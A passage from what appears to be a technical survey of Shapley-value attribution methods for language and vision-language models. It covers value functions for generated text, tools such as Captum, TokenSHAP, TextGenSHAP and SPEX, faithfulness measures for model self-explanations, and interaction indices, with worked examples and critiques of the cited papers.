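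In image models, the evidence favours defining Shapley values on the model's predictions. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022), which introduced ViT Shapley, found that a model trained to estimate these values outperformed a variety of attention- and gradient-based methods.

### What the axioms guarantee for attention

The axioms hold for the attention game, but they apply to the prediction only if the two games agree. Efficiency means that the scores add up to the total flow, or to the total in Eggen and colleagues' table, instead of the change in the model's output. For example, a classifier that gave every text the same probability would still have an attention flow of 1 to its classification token. Every word would be a null player in the prediction game, but some words would get positive scores.

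Symmetry can also be misleading. In "good acting, bad plot", suppose the model's attention treats "good" and "bad" identically. Plain attention methods then give them equal scores, even if one word raises the probability of positive sentiment and the other lowers it. These methods also give the same explanation for every class, because attention weights don't depend on the class being explained.

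Ethayarajh and Jurafsky use the null player axiom to support the stronger conclusion that if a token has flow in one layer but none in the next, the model has already extracted everything the token contains about the label. The bottleneck example shows why this doesn't follow. The algorithm can give either token zero flow, even though both have the same connections, and the result doesn't depend on the label.

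Weighting attention by gradients ties the scores to the model's prediction. If a classifier's output is constant, its gradients are zero, and so are the scores. The scores also differ between classes. But replacing negative gradients with zero removes the evidence against a class. Suppose two attention weights contribute 2 and −1.5 to the log odds in the linear approximation. Their combined effect is 0.5, but the method records 2 and 0, which gives a total of 2 and hides the second weight's negative effect.

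In the classification token game, the analyst can recover the signs by calculating one set of scores for positive sentiment and another for negative sentiment, then subtracting the second from the first. When the output is the log odds of positive sentiment, gradients that are negative in the first calculation are positive in the second, so the difference contains the full products of weights and gradients. These signed scores are still a linear approximation, and their sum may not equal the actual change in the output.

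Attention can also reduce the work of calculating real Shapley values. For a text of 300 tokens, the analyst could use gradient-weighted attention to select 12 candidates, keep the other 288 tokens in place, and run the model on all 4,096 coalitions of the 12. The resulting scores satisfy the axioms for the model's actual output, but they explain only the change between the full text and the text without those 12 tokens. A token left out of the 12 gets no credit even if it affects the output, so it is worth repeating the calculation with a few lower-ranked tokens.

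## Explaining generated text and long prompts

A classifier scores the same classes whatever the analyst removes, so the value function can use the score of one class for every coalition. A text generator has no fixed list of outputs. Asked which disease best fits "fever, rash, joint pain", a model might answer "Dengue fever", but without "rash" it might answer "This could be influenza". The Shapley formula requires a number for each coalition, but the model's output here is text.

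### Turning a response into a number

Let $x_S$ be the prompt with only the coalition $S$ present, and let $y_1,\dots,y_T$ be the tokens of the original response. The simplest value function is the log probability of the next token, $\log p(y_1\mid x_S)$. If the response begins with "Dengue", split into the tokens "Den" and "gue", this value function explains only "Den". SyntaxShap also explains only the next token.

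To explain the whole response, the analyst can hold it fixed and add up the log probabilities of its tokens:

$$v(S)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x_S,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

A single pass over the reduced prompt and the original response gives the probability of every response token, so the model doesn't have to generate new text. By additivity, a prompt word's score for the whole response is the sum of its scores for each response token. Some tokens contribute very little to this sum. For example, "gue" is almost certain after "Den", whatever the prompt contains.

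Many commercial models return text without the probabilities needed for this calculation. The analyst can then generate a new response $r(S)$ for each coalition and measure its similarity to the original response $r(N)$. If $e$ turns a text into a vector, a common choice is the cosine similarity

$$v(S)=\frac{e(r(S))\cdot e(r(N))}{\lVert e(r(S))\rVert\,\lVert e(r(N))\rVert}.$$

| Value function | Needs probabilities? | Generates new text? | Main weakness |
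|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability of the next token | yes | no | leaves out the rest of the response |
| Log probability of the full response | yes | no | treats a rewording as a change of answer |
| Similarity to the original response | no | yes | can miss a change of meaning |

The last weakness depends on how $e$ works. If it counts words and gives them equal weight, "The drug is safe" has a similarity of 0.89 to "The drug is not safe" and zero to "This medicine poses no danger." Vectors from a neural network handle rewording better, but they can still place a sentence close to its negation.

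*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) calls any such conversion from text to a number a *scalarizer*. Its framework works with several scalarizers and moves from large units of text to smaller ones, so the number of model runs grows only linearly. A model can also generate the number directly. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), researchers asked language models to classify financial records and include the probability of the positive class in their output. SHAP could then treat that probability as $v(S)$.

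### A fixed response in Captum

Captum is an open-source explanation library for PyTorch, a neural network framework. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes its tools for generated text, which use the log probability of a fixed response. The analyst chooses which parts of the prompt are players and supplies a replacement for each.

In their main example, the prompt is "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". The replacements include "Seattle", "WA" and "doctor", and the response to explain is "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." Shapley sampling gave these scores:

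| Prompt detail | Golf | Hiking | Cooking | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 | −0.25 |
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| FL | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| lawyer | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| His | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 | −0.10 |
| Sum | 3.13 | −1.76 | −1.30 | 0.07 |

Miglani and colleagues describe the scores as effects on probability, but a probability cannot change by more than 1, so a score of 1.08 must be a change in log probability. On that scale, Dave's details make golf about 23 times as likely as the replacements do, and hiking about a sixth as likely. "Palm Coast" contributes most to golf, but its total for the three hobbies is close to zero, so a single score for the full response would have hidden its influence. The scores for separate response tokens are therefore worth checking before they are added up.

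Miglani and colleagues point to a possible gender bias, because "Dave" and "His" both raise the probability of golf and lower that of cooking. However, treating the name, pronoun, city and state as separate players creates prompts in which Dave has "Her" interests or lives in "Palm Coast, WA". Grouping the name with the pronoun and the city with the state, which Captum supports, would avoid these combinations.

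They also explain a model's label for a favourable film review, using four labelled example reviews in the prompt as the players. All four had negative scores for the response "Positive", and the lowest, −0.28, was for an enthusiastic review labelled "Positive". The lost probability may have gone to some other wording instead of "Negative", so the difference between the two labels' log probabilities would be a better value function, as it is for a classifier with several classes.

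### When the same prompt gives different answers

The log probability of a fixed response is the same each time it is computed for a given coalition, apart from small numerical differences. Generated text often varies between runs because most systems sample each token from the model's probabilities, and the *temperature* setting controls how much the choices vary. With a similarity value function, $v(S)$ is then random and can differ between two runs on the same coalition.

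*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines which axioms still hold when a model's responses vary between runs. Efficiency holds in an ordinary game because the intermediate values cancel. For example, the value of "fever, rash" is added when calculating the contribution of "rash" and subtracted when calculating that of "joint pain". If the software generates a new response each time, the two values differ and don't fully cancel. The scores then have the right total on average, but usually not in any one explanation. *Caching*, which saves the first response for each coalition and reuses it, makes the total exact again.

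The null player axiom doesn't guarantee here that a word the model ignores will score zero. Naudot and colleagues prove that the axiom holds with or without a cache, but it requires a zero score only when all of a word's measured contributions are zero. An ignored word will rarely meet this condition, because the responses with and without it are separate random draws. If there are ten players and the similarity for a given coalition varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, the ignored word's score has a standard deviation of about 0.02, even when the analyst runs every coalition. Caching makes this error repeatable but doesn't reduce it.

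Similarity can also introduce a bias. The original response has a similarity of exactly 1 to itself, while new responses to the same full prompt might average 0.9. If the software reuses the original response to score the full prompt, a word the model ignores appears to add 0.1 whenever it arrives last. With ten players, that happens in a tenth of the orderings, so the word's average score is 0.01 instead of zero. Generating a second response for the full prompt removes this bias, and the axiom then holds in expectation.

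For ten players, a cache reduces the number of responses needed from $10\times2^{10}=10{,}240$ to 1,024. It doesn't make individual scores noisier, because each coalition occurs only once in the formula for a given player. With 10,240 responses, an analyst could generate ten per coalition and average their values, which would cut the noise by a factor of about three. Repeated sampling restores efficiency if the software saves the averages and reuses them, although Naudot and colleagues say it doesn't.

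They tested their methods on OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini with lists of 4 to 10 symptoms and a temperature of 0.2, using uncached Shapley values as the reference. Cached values agreed with the reference most consistently, agreement for leave-one-out fluctuated, and a sliding window of three symptoms fell in between. The reference is itself noisy, so a disagreement could come from either the reference or the method being tested.

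Unlike L-Shapley, the sliding window method keeps features outside the window in the prompt. With ten features and a window of three, it needs only 36 different prompts. Naudot and colleagues use a four-player game to prove that the method violates efficiency and symmetry. Their conclusion is correct, but their arithmetic omits the features outside the window. Their algorithm gives scores of 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5 in that game, not 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.

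### TokenSHAP

Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, explain a model's response from its text alone. Their method works as follows:

1. Generate a response to the full prompt.
2. Remove each token in turn and generate a new response.
3. Do the same for a random sample of other coalitions.
4. Measure each response's similarity to the original using TF-IDF, which counts words and gives rare ones more weight.
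5. Score a token by subtracting the average similarity without it from the average similarity with it, then normalise the scores.

The difference in step 5, taken over all coalitions, is the *Banzhaf value*, so step 5 doesn't estimate the Shapley value. The Banzhaf value gives each coalition the same weight, while the Shapley value gives each coalition size the same total weight. For "not very good", the Banzhaf values are −3, 0 and 0.5, which sum to −2.5, although the output changes by −3. In a 20-word prompt, 88% of all coalitions contain between 7 and 13 words, so the Banzhaf value mostly reflects prompts with about half their words missing.

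Always including the coalitions from step 2 makes the scores closer to leave-one-out scores. If there are no other coalitions, TokenSHAP ranks the words exactly as leave-one-out does. The published pseudocode never adds any others, because it caps the total number of coalitions at the number of tokens. The paper's experiments do include random coalitions, so "min" in the line that sets this cap is probably a misprint for "max".

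To test TokenSHAP, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions, and compared the average scores of the original and inserted words. The difference was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when they asked Llama 3 to rate the words, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should show almost no difference, so about half of TokenSHAP's result could be noise. The test also works only if the inserted words have little effect on the response, but a strange word can easily change it.

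The number of samples needed is another problem. In another experiment, adding random coalitions to the leave-one-out coalitions improved the estimates only when the sample covered at least 40% of all possible coalitions. Reaching that level takes about 400 responses for ten words and about 420,000 for twenty.

### Long documents and retrieved passages

Many question-answering systems search a collection of documents and add the best passages to the prompt. An analyst may want to know which passage led to the answer. Suppose the prompt contains ten passages with 1,000 tokens in total, and each run takes one second. If the passages are the players, an exact calculation takes $2^{10}=1{,}024$ runs, or about 17 minutes. Using tokens as the players, with 20 sampled orders, takes $20\times999+2=19{,}982$ runs, or about five and a half hours, and the scores still contain sampling error.

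*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) combines the two levels. It scores whole passages first, then the sentences in high-scoring passages, and finally the words in high-scoring sentences. This can miss repeated evidence. If four passages contain the same answer and share the credit equally, each gets 25%, so a cut-off at 30% of the total would exclude them all.

One value function treats the prompt's tokens as voters and possible answers as candidates. Each coalition of tokens elects the answer the model generates from it, so the analyst doesn't need to list the answers in advance. A token gets credit for an answer when adding the token raises that answer's probability, and the method ignores decreases.

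Because TextGenSHAP ignores decreases, its scores can differ from ordinary Shapley values. Suppose passage A alone leads to the answer "1912", passage B alone leads to "1915", and both together lead to "1915". The ordinary Shapley values for "1912" are 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, which sum to zero because the final answer isn't "1912". TextGenSHAP gives A 0.5 and B zero. This helps find alternative answers, but it hides the fact that adding B to A changes the answer from "1912" to "1915", and the scores no longer satisfy efficiency.

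Several techniques save time. The most general one works because many coalitions produce the same answer. The software keeps a tree of earlier answers, checks in one pass whether the model would produce any of them again, and generates text token by token only if it would not. For T5-FiD, a model that encodes each passage separately, the software encodes the passages once and then changes only which of them the decoder can attend to.

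Ordinary permutation sampling with ten documents and 100 orders took 12 to 20 hours per question for two other T5 models on one data-centre GPU. TextGenSHAP took about an hour or less. With ten orders, it cut the time for the larger model, T5-XXL, from about two hours to five minutes. Passage-level explanations of T5-FiD took less than ten seconds.

Enouen and colleagues also used passage scores to reorder search results. They measured the area under the recall curve, which is higher when relevant passages appear earlier:

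| Ranking method | Natural Questions | MIRACL, original labels | MIRACL, generated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original search order | 84.23 | 80.18 | 84.53 |
| TextGenSHAP | 88.53 | 77.33 | 86.43 |
| Banzhaf version, keeping 10% of passages | 88.74 | 82.38 | 86.53 |
| Attention | 88.35 | 78.27 | 84.30 |

TextGenSHAP improved the ranking on Natural Questions but worsened it on MIRACL with its original labels. Enouen and colleagues attribute this to the labels, which cover only ten passages per question. They had T5-XXL answer each question from the passages that people had marked as relevant, and also counted any passage containing one of these answers as relevant. TextGenSHAP does better with the new labels, but they come from a model closely related to the one that produced the scores. The Banzhaf version did best in all three columns, so the results show no advantage from the Shapley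 weights. Attention came within 0.2 points of TextGenSHAP on Natural Questions.

A high score means that a passage influenced the answer, whether or not the passage is true. The scores can still help a system find several plausible answers. Enouen and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions, using a measure that summarises accuracy across different numbers of retrieved passages. With three answers allowed per question, TextGenSHAP scored 66.16 and a simple majority vote scored 55.19.

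### TokenShapley's nearest-neighbour game

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids repeated runs of the language model by explaining a simpler system in its place. For each token in the source text, it stores the token and a vector for the words that precede it. To explain a token in the response, it converts the question and the response so far into the same kind of vector and looks for the closest stored vectors. A coalition of source tokens has a value of 1 if a vote among its nearest tokens gives the response token, and 0 otherwise.

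Their experiments use only the single nearest neighbour. Suppose the response token is "1912" and the closest stored tokens are, in order, "1912", "1915" and another "1912". Their Shapley values are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3. The value for "1915" is negative because adding it makes the vote wrong when the first "1912" is absent and the second is present. Computing exact values for all tokens takes time proportional to the length of the text with one neighbour, or to its square when several neighbours vote.

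This replacement changes what the scores mean, because the language model influences them only through its vectors and the response it wrote, and it never runs with part of the source missing. Suppose a model learned in training that the Titanic sank in 1912. TokenShapley can credit "1912" in the source even if the model would have given the same answer without that token. A source token can have a positive score only if it is identical to the response token, so "twelve" gets no credit for "12". The removal is also incomplete, because a removed token remains in the stored context of later tokens.

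Xiao and colleagues tested models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. On QuoteSum, where people have marked which passage supports each short answer, TokenShapley found the right passage in 91% to 93% of cases. With Mistral 7B, it reached 92.2%, compared with 80.7% for a method based on the similarity of internal vectors. However, that method's developers had reported 89.95%, and using their figure would reduce TokenShapley's advantage from more than 11 points to about two.

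These tests measure whether the scores point to the supporting text, not whether the model used it. Xiao and colleagues tested that on news summaries by removing the top-scored sentences and measuring how much less likely the original summary became. Their main competitor was ContextCite, which fits a linear model to the effects of removing random sets of sentences:

| Drop in log probability | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B |
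|---|---|---|
| ContextCite, 64 samples | 1.38 | 1.48 |
| TokenShapley | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| ContextCite, 8 samples | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Similarity of internal vectors | 0.72 | 0.30 |

ContextCite has an advantage because it optimises this quantity, but the result also shows a limitation of the nearest-neighbour game. TokenShapley finds quotations accurately with few model runs, whereas 64 runs of the real model gave better results for identifying what caused a response.

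### Measuring reliance on images and text

Models that accept images raise the question of how much an answer depends on the picture. In *MM-SHAP* (2022), Parcalabescu and Frank treat both text tokens and patches of the image as players. They add up the absolute Shapley values of each kind and report the text's share:

$$\text{T-SHAP}=\frac{\sum_{\text{text}}|\phi_j|}{\sum_{\text{text}}|\phi_j|+\sum_{\text{image}}|\phi_j|}.$$

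The measure doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. The original work covered encoders, some of which used images and text fairly evenly. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, extended the measure to four decoders with 7 billion parameters each. For longer outputs, they divide each output token's scores by the sum of those scores' absolute values, then average over the output tokens.

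On questions about photographs, the text's share was between 85% and 97%. The share fell by 1 to 30 percentage points when the models explained their answers, and it fell further when they reasoned before answering than when they explained afterwards. Parcalabescu and Frank ask why a model that made little use of the image for its answer would use it more for the explanation.

The text can have a high share of the credit even when the model needs the image to answer. Suppose a model answers correctly only if it has all eight words of the question and the one patch that shows the object. Each of these nine players gets 1/9 of the credit, so the text's share is 89%. Parcalabescu and Frank use similar numbers of text tokens and patches, but that doesn't prevent this problem when one patch holds all the visual evidence. If the whole question and the whole image were the only two players, each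 would get half.

The comparison between answers and explanations is also weakened because the method averages positive and negative scores over the output before taking absolute values. A prompt word that supports one output token and opposes another can end up with a score near zero. Explanations have more tokens than short answers, so more cancelling is possible. If text scores change sign more often than image scores, the text's share will fall even if the model doesn't use the image more.

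Parcalabescu and Frank leave open whether the models' design or the datasets cause the reliance on text. A model can guess the likely answer to many questions without the picture, which could explain a high text share.

### Comparing an answer with the model's own explanation

Language models can also explain their answers in words, but a plausible explanation may have little to do with what produced the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, propose a comparison called CC-SHAP:

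1. Calculate each input token's Shapley value for the answer, and divide these values by the sum of their absolute values.
2. Do the same for every token of the explanation, then average over its tokens.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between the two sets of scores. The result is 1 if they are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

For example, if three input tokens score 0.6, −0.1 and 0.3 for the answer and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for the explanation, CC-SHAP is 0.57. The second token counted slightly against the answer but counted toward the explanation.

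Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 language models on 100 examples from each of five tasks. One task, e-SNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another. For explanations written after the answer, the average results were:

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | −0.08 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.08 | 0.18 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.10 | 0.01 |

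Chat versions usually scored higher, though even their scores were close to zero on a scale up to 1. The researchers found no clear relationship between score and model size. In their later study of image models, three of the four had mostly negative scores on multiple-choice tasks, while the newest, mPLUG-Owl3, had positive ones.

Earlier tests of whether explanations are faithful edit the input or the model's reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Their results vary widely. For LLaMA 2 7B on e-SNLI, the share of explanations judged faithful ranged from 1% on one test to 65% on another. CC-SHAP needs no such edits, which Parcalabescu and Frank consider its main advantage. Its results agreed most often with those of a test that inserts words into the input and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions them.

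They call the result *self-consistency* because using the same input tokens for the answer and the explanation doesn't prove that the explanation is true. A model could rely on "awful" both to label a review negative and to generate a false reason for the label. They also argue that a faithful explanation requires similar contributions, which is doubtful because "The word 'awful' decided it" could be accurate even though generating that sentence may depend on other parts of the input that had no effect on the label.

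Sampling error could also explain some of the low values. For $p$ input tokens, Parcalabescu and Frank use only $2p+1$ coalitions, about as many as one random order and its reverse require. Suppose the exact scores for an answer and its explanation are identical, but each set of estimates has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the exact scores. If the errors are independent, CC-SHAP would be about 0.25 instead of 1. Shared errors could raise CC-SHAP if both estimates use the same coalitions.

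Parcalabescu and Frank repeated one task three times with seven of the models, and the average hardly changed. But averaging over 100 examples removes random variation and leaves this bias in place. Using more coalitions would help, but the calculation already takes about four minutes per example.

### How large the models have been

Falcon 40B, with 40 billion parameters, is the largest model of known size in any of these studies. Most of the others have between 3 and 13 billion. OpenAI hasn't published the size of gpt-4.1-mini, or of GPT-5.2, which Chen and Guo used for their risk scores in 2026. Both studies of OpenAI's models had few players, so they provide little evidence on whether token-level explanations are practical for such models.

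The same limit applies to *agent skills*, which are written instructions that a language model follows over many steps. *SkillShapley* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *What Is a Skill Worth?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treat parts of these instructions as players. In an example from *What Is a Skill Worth?*, 50 parts, ten orders, 40 test tasks and two removal rules would take 40,800 runs of the agent without shortcuts.

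## When one score per word is not enough

One score per player can't show which players work together, whether the players are three words or the 50 parts of an agent's instructions. In "not very good", the Shapley values are −3.17 for "not", −0.17 for "very" and 0.33 for "good". A model that just added those three numbers would have the same Shapley values but no interactions. It would give "very good" log odds of 0.17, a 54% chance of being positive, while the classifier in the example gives it log odds of 3, a 95% chance.

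*Interaction indices* keep some of this information by scoring groups of words as well as single words.

### Scoring a pair

Take two words $i$ and $j$ and a coalition $S$ that contains neither. Their interaction in that context is

$$\Delta_{ij}(S)=v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S),$$

which is how much the presence of $i$ changes the contribution of $j$. The *Shapley interaction index* averages this over all contexts:

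$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S).$$

The weights are those of an ordinary Shapley value in a game where $i$ and $j$ have merged into one player. With three words there are only two contexts, and each has a weight of 1/2:

| Pair | Third word absent | Third word present | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, good | −2 + 1 − 2 + 0 = −3 | −3 + 1 − 3 + 0 = −5 | −4 |
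| not, very | −1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 0 | −3 + 2 − 3 + 2 = −2 | −1 |
| very, good | 3 − 0 − 2 + 0 = 1 | −3 + 1 + 2 − 1 = −1 | 0 |

The −4 for "not" and "good" reflects the negation, which the single-word scores didn't show. The score for "very" and "good" is zero because "very" strengthens "good" by 1 when "not" is absent and weakens it by 1 when "not" is present, and the two effects cancel in the average. Pair scores can therefore hide interactions among three words, just as single-word scores hide interactions between two.

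The pieces $d(T)$ from the uniqueness proof give a shorter calculation, which also works for larger groups. For a group $G$,

$$I(G)=\sum_{T\supseteq G}\frac{d(T)}{|T|-|G|+1}.$$

For "not" and "good" this is $-3+\tfrac{-2}{2}=-4$. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) prints this formula with $d(G)$ in the numerator, but it should be $d(T)$, as in the paper's next line.

### Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap

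The Shapley interaction index does not satisfy the efficiency property. In the example, adding the pair scores to the Shapley values gives −8, although the output changes by −3, because the pair scores count effects that the Shapley values already include. Two later indices avoid this double counting. In both, the analyst chooses a maximum group size $\ell$, and the scores of all groups up to that size add up to the change in output. With $\ell=1$, both return the ordinary Shapley values.

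All three indices satisfy additivity, symmetry and the null player axiom, extended to groups, because each is a weighted sum of the pieces $d(T)$, the weights depend only on the sizes of the groups, and every piece that involves a null player is zero. They differ in how they handle an interaction that is too large to have its own score.

Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal proposed the *Shapley-Taylor* index in 2020. It scores groups of up to $\ell$ words and adds an axiom, *interaction distribution*, under which an effect that needs a whole group of words must not change the score of any proper subset with fewer than $\ell$ words. With $\ell=2$, each word keeps the score it has alone, and the pairs share the effects that need three or more words.

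Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar's *Faith-Shap* (2023) drops that axiom and requires the scores to be the best possible fit to $v$. It extends KernelSHAP's regression to groups: the weights on the coalitions are the same, and the fit must still be exact for the empty and full texts. Here are the results for the example with $\ell=2$:

| Index | not | very | good | not, very | not, good | very, good | Sum | Largest error |
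|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values only | −3.17 | −0.17 | 0.33 | – | – | – | −3 | 2.83 |
| Shapley-Taylor | −1 | 0 | 2 | −0.67 | −3.67 | 0.33 | −3 | 0.67 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.67 | 0.33 | 2.33 | −1 | −4 | 0 | −3 | 0.33 |

The last column shows how far the summed scores for a coalition can be from the model's output. Shapley-Taylor is exact for single words and wrong by 0.67 on all three pairs, while Faith-Shap spreads the error evenly over words and pairs. Shapley-Taylor's word scores are easier to interpret, since 2 is the effect of "good" on its own. Faith-Shap is better for predicting what the model will do with other parts of the text.

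Faith-Shap's pair scores match the Shapley interaction index here only because there are three words. If an effect requires four words together, each of the six pairs gets 1/3 of the effect under the Shapley interaction index, 3/10 under Faith-Shap and 1/6 under Shapley-Taylor. Faith-Shap also gives each of the four single words −1/5 of the effect, so its scores sum to the full effect.

The shapiq library computes these indices, but the number of scores grows quickly. A 100-word text has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Kang and colleagues note that shapiq's own benchmark has at most 20 players. In their experiments on film reviews, they could run Faith-Shap on texts of up to 15 words for groups of up to four words, and on texts of up to 63 words for pairs.

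### HEDGE: cutting a sentence where words interact least

One way to avoid so many groups is to consider only unbroken stretches of text. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, do this with HEDGE, which builds a tree from the top down:

1. Start with the whole text as one block.
2. For every possible cut in every block, measure the interaction between the two parts.
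3. Make the cut with the weakest interaction and score the two new blocks.
4. Repeat until only single words remain.

According to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), HEDGE uses the Shapley interaction index in step 2. HEDGE builds its tree from the model's outputs, whereas Partition SHAP's tree doesn't depend on the model. Choosing the first cut in an $n$-word text takes about $2n$ model runs, because HEDGE runs the model on the words before and the words after each possible cut.

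In "not very good", a cut after "not" has an interaction of $-3-(-1)-3=-5$, and a cut after "very" has one of $-3-(-1)-2=-4$. If the weakest interaction is the one closest to zero, the method cuts after "very", keeping "not very" together and separating "good". The tree describes how the classifier combines the words, so it can differ from the grammatical grouping most readers would choose, which keeps "very good" together.

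The survey reproduces an example from the original paper in which an LSTM misclassified a review containing "never fails". HEDGE's tree showed that the LSTM had not captured the interaction between the two words. ACD, an earlier method that merges neighbouring phrases from the bottom up, did not reveal this. HEDGE's explanation is useful because it points to the cause of the error, but this is only one example.

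*PE* (2024) criticises HEDGE for neglecting interactions between words that aren't adjacent. In "I do not think this film is good", where only "not" and "good" affect the output, every cut between those two words has an interaction of −4 and every earlier cut has an interaction of zero. HEDGE would therefore remove "I" and "do" first and keep "not think this film is good" as a block. The block correctly locates the negation but includes four words that don't affect the output. HE, a 2023 method by Ju and colleagues, removes the restriction to adjacent text, but *PE* describes it as slow.

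### SPEX: a few interactions among hundreds of words

Kang and colleagues take a different approach to long texts. They assume that only a small number of interactions matter, wherever the words are, and look for those without listing all the possible groups. Their method, SPEX, writes the value function as a *Fourier transform* over coalitions:

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T).$$

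Each group $T$ has one coefficient, $F(T)$, which is added to the output when an even number of the group's words are present and subtracted when an odd number are. In the example, the coefficients are 1.5 for "not", −0.25 for "good", −1 for "not, good", −0.25 for "not, very" and 0.25 for the full phrase. The empty group's coefficient is −0.25, which is the average output, and the other two coefficients are zero.

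These coefficients give the Shapley values directly:

$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{\substack{T\ni i\\|T|\text{ odd}}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|}.$$

For "not", this is $-2\left(1.5+\tfrac{0.25}{3}\right)=-3.17$. Only groups with an odd number of words appear in the sum, so changing the coefficient for "not, good", the second largest in the game, would not affect any Shapley value.

SPEX finds the large coefficients with a technique from digital communications:

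1. Choose 256 patterns of present and absent words such that the coefficients of all possible groups fall into 256 bins. Do this three times with different random patterns. If few coefficients are large, many bins will contain only one of them.
2. Repeat each set of runs with some of the words switched, so that present words become absent and the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if the switch affects an odd number of the words in its group.
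3. Use the sequence of sign changes in each bin to work out which words belong to the group. The switches follow an error-correcting code, so small coefficients in the same bin act like noise on a telephone line and usually don't prevent the decoding.
4. Subtract each coefficient found from the other bins that contain it, and decode again.

For a text of 216 to 466 words, step 2 uses 46 versions of each pattern (including the original), which makes $3\times256\times46=35{,}328$ runs in total. The total rises slowly with length, from 21,504 runs for texts of 12 to 36 words to 43,008 runs for texts of 974 to 1,992 words. For texts of up to 14 words, it would take fewer runs to evaluate every coalition.

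Kang and colleagues measured how well the result predicts the model's output on 10,000 random coalitions per text. They report $R^2$, the share of the variation in outputs that an explanation reproduces. It is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for one no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. These are the results for film reviews with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT:

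| Words in the review | SPEX | LIME | SHAP | Faith-Shap, pairs | Shapley-Taylor, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 | 0.82 | −0.30 |
| 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 | – | – |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 | – | – |

SHAP's figures are very low, but this test doesn't measure what Shapley values are for. The test's random coalitions contain about half of the words, whereas the Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight and must match the model's output on the full text exactly. For "not very good", the exact Shapley values have an $R^2$ of only 0.21, while the best additive scores for this test reach 0.67. Kang and colleagues call SHAP's low figures unsurprising. Sampling error probably lowers them further in long reviews. LIME is the fairer comparison,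 and its results suggest that interactions account for roughly another tenth to a quarter of the variation.

The gain was larger on HotpotQA, where a language model has to combine sentences from several articles to answer a question. With 8 to 15 sentences as players, SPEX reached 0.87 and LIME 0.38. On DROP, which involves counting and arithmetic, SPEX reached only 0.48 and LIME 0.43 for texts of 256 to 511 words.

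Interactions can help with debugging. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a puzzle in which a runaway trolley was heading *away* from five people and pulling a lever might strain the user. When asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever", which fits the suspicion that the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle.

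Llama 3.2 3B was right only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the sentence about physical strain, and deleting that sentence raised the accuracy to 20.8%. The deletion is better evidence than the first result because it tests a prediction from the explanation on the model.

SPEX's output can still be hard to use because, as Kang and colleagues admit, reading its coefficients by hand is slow. For reviews of 256 to 511 words, SPEX kept about 100 coefficients on average. That is fewer than the number of words, but each coefficient may describe a combination of several words.

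### ProxySPEX: fitting trees first

Yang and colleagues measured 17 milliseconds per run for BERT, so 35,328 runs would take about ten minutes. With a large language model, they could take many hours. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of runs by assuming that interactions are *hierarchical*, meaning that if a group of three words has a large coefficient, the pairs within it usually do too.

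They checked this on 20 examples from each of two tasks, sentiment analysis and image captioning. For each group with a large coefficient, they removed one word at a time and checked whether the smaller group also had a large coefficient. It did in more than 80% of cases.

That figure partly reflects the Fourier transform itself. The −2 effect that needs all three words of "not very good" contributes 0.25 or −0.25 to the coefficient of every subset of the phrase, including the single words. An idiom that matters only as a whole would therefore look perfectly hierarchical. The finding still justifies the method, which relies on a group of words and its subsets having large coefficients together, but it doesn't show that language models build complex interactions out of simpler ones.

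ProxySPEX works as follows:

1. Run the model on random coalitions.
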